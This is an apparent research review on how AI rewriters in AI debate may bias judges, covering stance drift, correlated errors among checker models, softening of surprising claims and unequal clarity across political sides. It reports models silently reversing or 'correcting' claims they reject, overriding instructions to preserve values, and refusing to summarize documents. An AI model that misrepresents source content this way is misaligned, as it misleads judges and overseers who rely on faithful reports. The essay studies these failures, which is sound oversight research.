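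Other crossings may be scoring errors. The combined classifiers were right on 86.6 percent of the Twitter posts and 90.1 percent of the web arguments, and they did worst on feminism, at 81.6 percent. Those tests used human writing, but the study depends on scores for model writing. The researchers also dropped originals that the classifiers had misclassified but could not do the same for rewrites, so some apparent crossings would occur even if the rewriter preserved every stance. But random mistakes should appear in both directions. For Gemma's edits on feminism, the ratio was 60.8 to 0.4, so either the stances really shifted or the classifiers consistently mistake model prose for feminist prose. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest involving human participants, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

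The scores are also limited as evidence about debate because they measure how clearly a text resembles one side's writing, not how strong its reasons are. A judge already knows which side each debater is on, so a rewrite that only makes the side more obvious may not change the margin.

### A pull toward the model's neutral point

Tsirtsis and colleagues also describe the effect of editing with a simple formula:

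*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*

Here *x* is the original score and *f*(*x*) is the score after rewriting. The number *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original position that remains after rewriting. The number *v* is the model's neutral point, the one score that rewriting leaves unchanged. Rewriting moves all other scores toward *v*.

Suppose *m* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.6, so the rewriter treats a mildly favorable position as neutral. An argument at 0.9 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Its opponent at 0.1 becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Both started 0.40 from the midpoint of the scale. The first is now 0.34 away and the second 0.30, so the favored side has lost 0.06 and its opponent 0.10. Someone who saw only the favored argument would correctly conclude that the rewriter had toned it down, but would miss that the rewriter helped that side by toning down its opponent more.

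For two opponents who start equally far from the midpoint, the difference between their losses is (1 − *m*)(2*v* − 1), or 0.04 in this example, no matter how extreme their arguments are. The difference is zero when *v* is 0.5, however strongly the rewriter pulls, and it grows as the neutral point moves away from the middle.

The formula is too simple to predict actual rewrites, because it can never move posts on both sides toward the extremes. The feminist post went from 0.704 to 0.965, while Gemma 3 27B moved a post by someone afraid of becoming a vicar from 0.231 to 0.061. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues likewise found that polarization was more common than the reverse in all nine models, partly because of reading errors. For their simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues replaced the formula's straight line with curves fitted to the actual edits.

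The simulations modeled social networks, where people read each other's edited posts, adjust their opinions and post again. When 60 percent of users let Gemma edit their posts, the average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round of editing. A debate could have a small feedback loop of this kind if the debaters answer each other's rewritten arguments, but not if they answer the originals.

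### Why do models from different companies lean alike?

The models in *IssueBench* came from four families, and their opinions were nearly the same. When the researchers compared how often each pair of models took each stance, the largest difference was 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). On 17 of the 20 issues with voter data, the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters in the United States. The models differed mainly on Chinese politics, where Qwen, the only model developed mainly in China, was more favorable to the government than the others.

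Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that models lean alike because they learn from largely the same internet text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three open models whose training data do not overlap. They sampled documents from each collection and measured how often the documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. On average, the collections' positions had a correlation of 0.96 with each other, and a model's positions had a correlation of 0.88 with those of its own training data. Companies can therefore end up with similar models without sharing data, because separate samples of mostly English text already lean the same way.

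These correlations cannot prove that the text caused the opinions, because they cover only eight policies and no experiment changed the data. Later training may add to the effect. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the initial training data, and by a factor of about 6.3 in the examples that taught one model to follow instructions. *IssueBench* raises another possibility, that companies train models to be fair and kind and that some political positions follow from that.

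Models that share an opinion don't always lean the same way when they edit text. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarized equal numbers of left-, center- and right-leaning news articles. The model families leaned in different directions, and 49.5 to 56.4 percent of the summaries from Llama 3 models leaned right. Yet Llama 3.1 was among the models that sided with Democratic voters in *IssueBench*.

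Instructions can also override a bias that several models share. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature on X in which the model Grok explains a post, and tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Grok supported the pro-life posts more often, by an estimated 24 percentage points, although other models had edited posts in the opposite direction. The bias was no longer significant after the researchers removed one guideline, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary." Someone writing a prompt for a debate rewriter could introduce a similar bias without noticing.

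### Can a second model check the first?

Having another company's model compare each rewrite with its original may not catch the bias if both models share the same opinion. In the ring-road debate, the rewriter turned a two-minute increase in trip times into "showed little improvement." A checker that also expects wider roads to speed up traffic may well accept that as a fair paraphrase.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a second or third opinion adds when models judge which of two answers is better. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

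*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three counted as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent models. Two such models would count as about 1.3 by the same formula. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) does report a higher correlation between models from the same company, but it also finds that more accurate models share more of their errors.

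Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models overlapped much less with those of small open-weight models, with a correlation of only 0.07. Those errors were mistakes in ranking answers, not political opinions, so the low correlation is weak support for using a small model as a checker. In *IssueBench*, the small and large models of each family held almost identical opinions, and the families barely differed. A small checker could therefore make different mistakes from the rewriter and still share the opinion that caused the tilt. The checker's stated opinion on the question under debate would be a better guide to its bias than its size or maker, though the exception on atheism shows that even a stated opinion can predict the wrong direction. A panel of rewriters has the same problem if all its members lean toward one side.

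## Do rewriters make surprising claims more ordinary?

Smoothing can weaken or narrow factual claims as well as opinions on contested questions. Experiments show that models often do this to false claims about health and social groups, but rarely to obscure facts. Surprising but true claims matter most in a debate, but the evidence on them is thin and indirect.

### Why is an unlikely claim harder to paraphrase?

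A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one, usually one of the most likely. In a paraphrase, those probabilities depend on the source text and on patterns the model learned in training, so the model tends to choose wording that fits the source and resembles what people usually write.

A simplified formula treats these influences as separate:

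*odds of the exact wording = odds from the source × odds from the prior*

In the ring-road debate, the rewriter could keep "took two minutes longer" or soften it to "showed little improvement." Suppose the source favors the exact wording 10 to 1. If the model's prior favors neither wording, the model softens the claim in one rewrite out of 11. If the prior favors the softer wording 5 to 1, the odds of the exact wording fall to 2 to 1, and the model softens one out of three.

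An argument usually contains several such choices. If there are three and they are independent, all three exact wordings survive about 75 percent of the time in the first case and about 30 percent in the second. Real choices aren't independent, because each word affects the next. For example, "improvement" follows "showed little" almost automatically.

The prior has the most influence where several wordings seem acceptable. A model is unlikely to replace "longer" with "shorter," because the source clearly rules that out. It is less clear whether "two minutes longer" may become "slightly longer" or "no faster." A house style creates more of these choices, because the rewriter has to reword sentences it could otherwise have copied.

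### An example where the surprising side is right

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining closed door. Switching wins two times in three, because it wins whenever the first pick was wrong, but most people expect the two closed doors to be equally likely to hide the car.

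Suppose one debater argues for the correct answer: "Switch every time. The host knows where the car is and never opens that door, so the host's choice gives you information. The other closed door hides the car in two games out of three." The other debater says that two doors remain, so each has a one-half chance of hiding the car.

A rewriter that also assigns switching a one-half chance of winning might turn the first argument into this: "Switching may help in some games. The host opens a door with a goat behind it, which leaves two doors. The other door could be the better choice."

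The word "may" replaces a precise figure with a possibility, and "in some games" narrows advice that applied to every game. The rewrite also replaces the unfamiliar point about the host's choice with the familiar picture of two remaining doors. A rewriter that went further could mistakenly "correct" the figure from two games in three to one in two.

The rewrite's most damaging omission is that the host knows where the car is. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, a host who knows this has to open door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others, and opens door 3 half the time. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to hide the car. A host who opened one of the two doors at random, and happened to reveal a goat, would have opened door 3 half the time in both cases, so the two doors would be equally likely.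 The rewrite is consistent with either kind of host, so a judge who reasons carefully from it has no grounds for rejecting the answer of one half, and could pick the wrong debater without making any mistake.

The Monty Hall problem is so famous that a current model would probably preserve the correct answer. The version in which the host opens a door at random is a harder test, because the familiar answer of two thirds is wrong. A rewriter might well turn the random host back into the usual one. Models make a similar error when they reason. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked models to reason from premises that contradicted what they had learned, and the models often fell back on their stored knowledge.

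### Can models repeat text that looks wrong?

A simple way to measure how strongly a model's prior affects its output is to have the model copy a sentence that contains something odd. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In Resisting Correction, one of the 11 winning tasks, models had to repeat a sentence with a small oddity, such as "prios" for "priors" or a famous quotation with one word changed. The researchers compared the probability of the odd word with that of the usual one.

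Small models typically repeated the odd word, while larger models more often replaced it. The failure was worse in two series of models with extra training to follow instructions. Accuracy began to recover at the largest sizes in some series, but the largest model did better than the smallest only in the Chinchilla series. McKenzie and colleagues warned that strong priors could become a problem wherever conventional wisdom is wrong.

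Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, repeated the task with Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, which can reason at length before answering. All three became more accurate as they reasoned for longer. The retest varied the amount of reasoning, not model size, so it doesn't show that larger models avoid the problem. On a similar task, where a well-known saying had to end with an unusual word, o4-mini and o3 improved with more reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

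Resisting Correction shows that a model's prior can override an explicit instruction, but its evidence comes from misspelled words, which are very different from unwelcome claims. Correcting a typo does no harm in a debate, and nobody asks a debate rewriter to copy word for word.

### What happens to claims that a model rejects?

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair followed the same template and presented a claim as the finding of a large study, but one claim agreed with what models accept and the other contradicted it. The researchers had 22 model versions summarize the documents, and another model checked each summary. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a clearly separate disclaimer.

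Every model reported claims it accepted more faithfully than claims that conflicted with its opinions. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and failed to report about a third of the conflicting claims as written. Within families, larger models generally had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion.

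The kind of failure matters as much as the rate. On safety-related claims, which covered misinformation about health and science and prejudice against social groups, Claude refused to summarize 46.6 percent of the conflicting documents, which a judge would notice, and reversed the claim in only 1.3 percent. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 more often reported the opposite of what the document claimed, with no sign that it had changed anything. Its reversal rate on these documents rose from 6.2 percent to 46.9 percent after a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers.

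Reasoning did not help with summarizing as it had with copying. When Llama 3.1 70B reasoned before summarizing, its gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude usually used its reasoning to assess whether the document was credible, which was not the task. Extra reasoning may help a model recognize that it should copy an odd word, but it also lets the model dispute a claim.

This experiment provides limited evidence about honest rewriting, partly because some of the gap comes from safety training, which teaches models not to spread harmful claims. When the researchers trained a model without the safety examples, its faithfulness on the safety documents rose by 7.5 points. In a version of the test where models answered a question about each document, the gap for open-weight models averaged 30.6 points on safety claims, 9.5 on factual and mathematical errors, and only 0.5 on contested political,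 historical and scientific claims. The 0.5-point gap doesn't necessarily contradict the shifts in political posts that Tsirtsis and colleagues found. Checking whether one sentence reports a claim correctly can miss a gradual change in stance, and summarizing a study calls for less polishing than rewriting a social media post.

Apart from the contested claims, those that conflicted with accepted knowledge were also false. A model that misreports a true claim because it rates the claim false would make the same error, but the experiment didn't test this directly. The nearest evidence is that only 42.4 percent of Claude's summaries after reasoning were faithful even when the claims agreed with accepted knowledge. Claude often presented the document as a parody or a thought experiment. Zahraei and colleagues attribute this to the model treating correct but counterintuitive claims as suspect,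 just as it treats false ones.

The effect is much smaller for ordinary facts. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models short database records about Czech and Slovak people, places and events, and told them to turn each record into one or a few sentences. Some records were accurate, while others contained a wrong name, date or place that the researchers had swapped in. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' sentences were only 0.049 points less faithful to the altered records than to the accurate ones.

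One possible reason is that the models lacked the knowledge to detect the errors. The best model correctly sorted records into true, altered and invented 54.2 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. But this is not the whole explanation, because the largest models scored almost the same on records they had themselves labeled as altered (4.92) as on those they had labeled as true (4.94). They mostly wrote down what they were given even when they detected a conflict.

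In one of the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain from 2013 to the real year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly. Such a "correction" is the most damaging kind of smoothing, because the judge sees a fluent, plausible sentence and has no reason to doubt it. A low error rate offers little protection if the errors change the facts that decide a debate.

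Kochelka and colleagues also found that the result depended on the scoring model. The loss of faithfulness was 0.177 points when scored by DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, more than three times the figure from Kimi K3, which agreed better with human annotators. Even Kimi K3 scored sentences about true records higher than people did, by more than the entire loss it measured. Experiments that score smoothing with a single model, such as those by Zahraei and colleagues, face the same risk, although gaps of 20 or 30 points are hard to explain this way.

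### Does smoothing add hedges or remove them?

A hedge is a word such as "may" or "suggests" that makes a claim sound less certain. The rewriter added hedges in the Monty Hall example. Zahraei and colleagues saw this too when seven models summarized 328 real posts containing health misinformation. The most common failure was weakened certainty, while only 2 of 4,592 summaries reversed a claim outright. The researchers suggest that the posts stated their claims less forcefully than the formal documents did.

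Paraphrases of ordinary scientific and medical text more often make claims sound more certain than less certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A separate model compared the certainty of each sentence before and after. Between 37.5 and 64 percent of the scientific paraphrases changed the level of certainty, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In one example, a radiology report listed a lung disease among the possible explanations for a finding, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

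The study's 129 annotators agreed only weakly about how certain a sentence sounded, so some of the smaller changes may not affect a judge, but the overall direction still matters. When the models picked the likeliest token at every step, distortion grew, mainly because the rewrites sounded more certain. This fits the idea that confident sentences are the ordinary ones for a model.

Both patterns could come from the same prior. A rewriter might add "may" to a claim it doubts and drop "may" from one it considers obvious. In a debate, that would weaken the side with the surprising claim and strengthen the side with the ordinary one. Belem and colleagues did not compare surprising findings with expected ones, so their results neither confirm this nor rule it out, but they do show that rewriters do not generally add hedges.

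### How does training favor familiar text?

Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, and people seem to like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public data set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The answer that was more predictable to a language model tended to be rated more helpful overall. Predictable answers may also be clearer, which would be a good reason to prefer them, so the result doesn't prove that raters dislike unusual ideas.

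*Verbalized Sampling* models a rating as the sum of an answer's true quality, a bonus for predictability and random error:

*r* = *r*₍true₎ + *α* log *p* + *error*

Here *p* is the probability, before this training, that the model gives the answer, and *α* is the strength of the bias. Estimates of *α* were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which model measured predictability. In theory, training on such ratings raises the probabilities of equally good answers to the power *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*, where *β* controls how close the trained model has to stay to the original.

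Suppose *γ* is 2 and raters consider the exact and softened wordings equally good. Odds of 2 to 1 for the exact wording become 4 to 1, so training protects the claim. But if a claim is so surprising that the odds for the exact wording are only 1 to 2, they become 1 to 4, and the model softens the claim in four rewrites out of five instead of two out of three. Such training would therefore make the model soften surprising claims more consistently, turning what might have been random error into systematic bias. Raters who compared each paraphrase with its source would mark down the softened wording, which would reduce the effect.

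Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for the same tendency in two families of small models that both wrote and judged short stories. Training made the stories more predictable, by 7 to 9 percent per token in one family and 24 to 25 percent in the other, but it barely changed the models' preference for predictable stories when they judged. If that also holds for arguments, a judge would not reward predictable wording for its own sake, and rewriting that makes an argument more predictable would affect verdicts mainly through the content it removes.

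### Is one rewrite safer than many?

In several experiments, models repeatedly rewrite their own output. In Wang, Li and colleagues' *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased sentences 15 times in a row. The paraphrases grew more predictable and settled into a two-step cycle, each resembling the one two rounds earlier. In one original sentence, the filibuster stopped 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition." After nine rounds, it stopped a simple majority of 51 senators from "dominating the minority." The paraphrase lost the vivid verb but kept the claim, which is what a house style should do.

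Rewriting distorts facts more when the process is harder. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had models translate texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news item, a slab fell off a lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the slab had only damaged the car. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for an accident and an explosion. Tighter instructions reduced the drift. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that, over 50 rounds, open-ended tasks pulled texts toward a common tone more strongly than rephrasing did. It also found that the results of the first round often did not predict those of the last.

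The danger for debate is smaller than these studies suggest, because the rewriter normally works once on each turn and starts from the debater's own words. Under the simple formula that Tsirtsis and colleagues used, if each rewrite keeps 80 percent of a text's distance from the model's neutral point, five rewrites keep 33 percent and 15 keep less than 4 percent. Errors could still accumulate if debaters quote each other's rewritten arguments and the rewriter paraphrases the quotations. A claim rewritten three times this way would keep about 51 percent of its original distance.

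Even a single rewrite can change a text substantially. In the radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 percent of sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. In the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite, so stopping after one would have prevented little of it.

### What if the ordinary answer is usually right?

One possible defense of toning down surprising claims is that most of them are false. A debater assigned the wrong answer may rely on striking claims, and a rewriter that tones them down could protect a judge who knows too little to doubt them. If the judge doesn't know the consensus, even a crude push toward it gives them some information.

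Suppose a judge is right in 80 percent of debates without smoothing, and smoothing raises this to 85 percent when the ordinary answer is correct but lowers it to 50 percent when the surprising one is. Smoothing then helps overall only if the ordinary answer is correct in more than six debates out of seven. The ordinary answer may well be correct more often than that across all questions, but people would not hold debates on questions where the judge can simply trust it. The remaining questions will include more cases where the ordinary answer is wrong, and many where neither side is defending the ordinary answer.

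A judge should count a consensus only once, even if it is reliable. Suppose a judge knows that the ordinary answer is right nine times out of ten in some field, so the odds start at 9 to 1 in its favor. If the debate then produces evidence that favors the surprising answer 20 to 1, the combined odds are 20 to 9 for the surprising answer. But if the rewriter's smoothing weakens that evidence to 5 to 1, the odds become 9 to 5 for the ordinary answer, and the judge wrongly favors the ordinary answer. The judge's starting odds already included the consensus, and the rewriter counted it again without the judge knowing.

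Debate also has a better way to bring in the consensus than through the rewriter. The debater defending the more ordinary claim can point out that most experts agree with it, and the opponent can explain why they might be wrong, so the judge hears both arguments. If the rewriter silently shifts a claim toward the consensus, nobody can respond to the change.

Smoothing can also protect false claims from refutation. Suppose a debater says that switching doors in the Monty Hall problem wins nine games out of ten. The opponent could refute this with a few lines of arithmetic. But if the rewriter changes it to "switching may improve your chances," the claim becomes true. The opponent's correction then looks like quibbling, and the judge can't see how far the debater overstated the case.

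## Does a rewriter explain the side it agrees with more clearly?

A paraphrase can keep every claim in an argument and still make the argument easier or harder to follow. If a rewriter makes one side clearer than the other, that side gains an advantage that fact-checking would not reveal. We have good reason to suspect such a bias, but no published experiment appears to have measured it in rewritten debates. The best evidence, which comes from models that write arguments rather than rewrite them, shows that models often treat opposing sides unequally, though not always in favor of the side they agree with.

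### How could this happen without intent?

Most everyday arguments leave something out. "It's raining, so take an umbrella" doesn't mention that umbrellas keep people dry. An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) explains that restoring the missing part takes knowledge of the subject as well as an analysis of the argument's structure. Language models can learn to do this. In *Mind the Gap* (2023), researchers marked where a step was missing in learners' arguments and had models generate it. A manual check of 30 arguments suggested that the approach worked.

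The arguments on both sides of a debate have gaps that aren't marked for the rewriter. As in the ring-road debate, the rewriter will most readily fill a gap when its prior already contains the missing step. Suppose a town is deciding whether its high school should start at 8 or at 9, and the rewriter's prior is that teenagers learn better with a later start. The two arguments below are a mirrored pair: they have the same structure and evidence but opposite conclusions.

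| Side | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 9 | "Westfield School moved its start from 8 to 9. Average grades rose 4 percent the next year. We should start at 9." | "After Westfield School moved its start from 8 to 9, average grades rose 4 percent. A later start lets teenagers sleep longer, which helps them concentrate. The school should therefore start at 9." |
| Start at 8 | "Eastfield School moved its start from 9 to 8. Average grades rose 4 percent the next year. We should start at 8." | "Eastfield School reported a 4 percent rise in average grades after moving its start from 9 to 8, although other factors may have contributed. This may support starting at 8." |

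Neither original explains how the starting time would affect grades, but the rewriter added an explanation for Westfield. It could have added one for Eastfield too, for example that an earlier finish leaves more of the afternoon for homework. Instead it weakened "should" to "may support" and added a caveat about other factors, which applies just as much to Westfield. Both rewrites keep the 4 percent figure, and someone who read only one of them would find little to object to.

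If the judge found the original arguments equally strong, the margin would start at zero. An explanation that adds 0.3 to the case for the later start and a caveat that takes 0.1 from the opposing case would raise the margin to 0.4, making the judge about 60 percent confident in the later start.

Belief can also affect whether an argument seems to need a caveat. *Evaluating Large Language Models with NeuBAROCO* (2023) illustrates belief bias with the premises that some animals are human beings and all animals are tomatoes. These imply that some human beings are tomatoes, but people may reject the valid reasoning because the conclusion is absurd. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes a similar confusion in language models. A rewriter with this bias might hedge a sound argument because its conclusion seems unlikely.

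But the same bias could have the opposite effect on explanations. A rewriter that finds a conclusion obvious may treat the argument for it as complete and leave out the sentence about sleep. It might then explain the unfamiliar argument in full because that argument seems to need it.

A rewriter could explain the side it agrees with more clearly without wanting that side to win. People sometimes reason toward a conclusion they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, but models may not do the same. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four studies of how people form political opinions. No model's answers correlated strongly with people's across the four studies, although several models declined to answer so often that the researchers dropped them from some comparisons. The models' ratings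 of an argument's strength also sometimes differed from their opinions on the policy.

A model may also explain a position clearly because the position is common in its training data, whether or not the model agrees with it. For example, a model may reject the ontological argument for God's existence and still explain each step well, because philosophy textbooks explain it so often. A test of rewriters would have to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of familiarity.

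### What comes closest to a direct test?

A direct test would give a rewriter finished arguments from both sides and measure how well readers understood each rewrite. The closest study, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), had models summarize speeches from the European Parliament. The summaries covered some speakers more fully than others, depending on when they spoke, their language and their party. Claude models in particular covered left-of-center parties more completely than other groups.

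These models restated other people's arguments, as a rewriter does, but a summary has to leave out most of its source, while a rewriter can keep nearly everything. A summary can also mention every point a speaker made without making any of them clear. The result shows unequal coverage, which could come from political opinion or from differences in how the parties' speakers present their points.

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) represents a debate as a structure of arguments for and against particular policy provisions, then uses five metrics to check how faithfully a summary preserves that structure. The same method could show whether a rewriter adds a link between evidence and conclusion on one side and drops one on the other. Huber and Niklaus found that models generally shortened longer texts, but text length can't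 show whether links were added or dropped, because a shorter argument may still keep all of them.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether a debater's own beliefs affect its chances of winning. They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for a clear stance on each question, repeated the question five times, and then reworded it. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers.

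The models then debated each other in three turns of about 200 words per side, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The debaters took turns in one version and wrote at the same time in the other. In the simultaneous version, each model argued both sides of every question, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. In that version, o3 won 69 percent of its debates against GPT-4o, 61 percent against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 won 56 percent against GPT-4o and 63 percent against Gemini, and GPT-4o won 56 percent against Gemini.

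Those percentages compare models, not beliefs. To isolate the effect of belief, the researchers treated each model as two competitors, one arguing for its beliefs and one against them. They gave each competitor an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. If *A* and *B* are the ratings of two competitors, then:

*probability that the first wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))*

Debaters with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points raises that to about 64 percent. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. The study reports this advantage only as ratings, not as win percentages. Its size depended on the format, and for Gemini it was large when both sides wrote at once but fairly small when they took turns. The advantage also appeared when models had no opponent and only answered the judge's questions.

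A second comparison seems to contradict the first. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments, each pair written by one model on the same question, with one argument for that model's belief and one against. Without being told which was which, it more often chose the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. All three preferences were highly significant (*p* < 0.0001), but they could still be small. Three pairs per question from each of four models make 1,740 comparisons per criterion, enough for a preference of just under 55 percent to reach that significance level.

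Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, which readers may mistake for quality. They doubt that this carries over to models. An unpopular position may simply need more explanation. One of their dilemmas asks whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. A debater who says no can rely on what most readers already accept, while one who says yes has to supply reasons and examples.

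The same possibility could explain why the clearer arguments lost. When both debaters wrote at once, the judge picked the same side of a question in 84.5 percent of its verdicts on average, regardless of which models were debating. The researchers infer that the judge's own beliefs mattered a great deal. Some of the questions are easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go. On these, the debaters and the judge probably agree, so the side the debaters believe in would win even with a weaker explanation.

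The win rates therefore give little support to the idea that models explain their own beliefs better, and the clarity ratings count against it. If those ratings carried over to paraphrasing, the bias could favor the side the rewriter *disagrees* with. But they may not carry over, because the debaters were instructed to win, which could have led them to put more effort into a difficult case, and a rewriter has no such instruction. A rewriter also starts from the debater's explanation, so the quality of its paraphrase depends partly on what the debater wrote.

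### Do models treat political opponents alike?

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared how models write about matching subjects on the left and right. Their 50 pairs include socialism and capitalism, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. They used five prompt wordings to ask each model to explain or argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers. In one published example, GPT-5.5 listed many charges against Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering to criticize particular laws and movements instead.

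GPT-5.5 also served as the judge and gave each model two scores:

- **Sentiment consistency** measures how similar the two answers in a pair are in tone, framing and scrutiny. The judge works from a list of 38 techniques, including leaving out explanatory context and hedging inconvenient facts while stating convenient ones flatly.
- **Helpfulness consistency** is the average helpfulness of all the answers, each rated separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

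The researchers use both scores because a model could do well on either one for the wrong reason. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 48.6 percent for sentiment but only 24.4 percent for helpfulness. The researchers expect this pattern from a model that is equally cautious about everything.

The helpfulness score averages results across both sides, so it can't show whether a model treats them differently. A model that scored 100 percent on left-coded subjects and 50 percent on right-coded ones would get 75 percent, the same as a model that scored 75 percent on both. The sentiment score does measure the difference between the sides, but it doesn't show which side the model favored. A model that favored the left in half the pairs and the right in the other half could score the same as one that always favored the left.

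The table gives results for several leading models from spring 2026 and for Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, before and after training for consistency. The last column gives Phan and colleagues' results for the same models on a separate test, which Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
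|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

The judge can give partial credit for slight bias, so a sentiment score of 38.0 percent does not mean that 62 percent of the pairs were biased. The score also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-5.5 got 41.7 percent when Claude Opus 4.7 judged and 26.8 percent when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. With Gemini as judge, GPT-5.5 fell from third place to last among six leading models.

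The wording of the prompt mattered even more for some models. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average of the leading models. It scored 18.0 percent for sentiment on plain "Tell me how" prompts, 39.8 percent when the same prompts ended with "Don't hold back!", and 71.0 percent on prompts beginning "Argue that." GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 43.0 percent on the "Argue that" prompts, which are the closest to what a debater does.

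Some of the unequal treatment may also be fair. The pairs include systemic racism paired with rugged individualism, and the grocery chain Whole Foods paired with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. The two items in each pair play similar roles in American politics, but an accurate writer would not say the same things about both. Debates raise the same difficulty because one side often has better evidence, and a faithful rewriter should preserve that difference.

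The study also allows a rough check of whether models with stronger political leanings treat the two sides less equally. The researchers had models choose between policy proposals and placed them on an axis where Democratic politicians have negative values and Republicans positive ones. GPT-5.5 was at −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0 and Grok 4.3 at +3.0. Grok was closest to the middle but had the lowest sentiment score of the three, while the other two had nearly equal sentiment scores. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results don't suggest that more moderate models treat both sides more equally.

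### Why does Anthropic's test give such high scores?

Anthropic's test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair consists of requests for help with the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as a case for Democratic health care policy and one for Republican policy. A grader model decides whether the two answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company was still using the test in September 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

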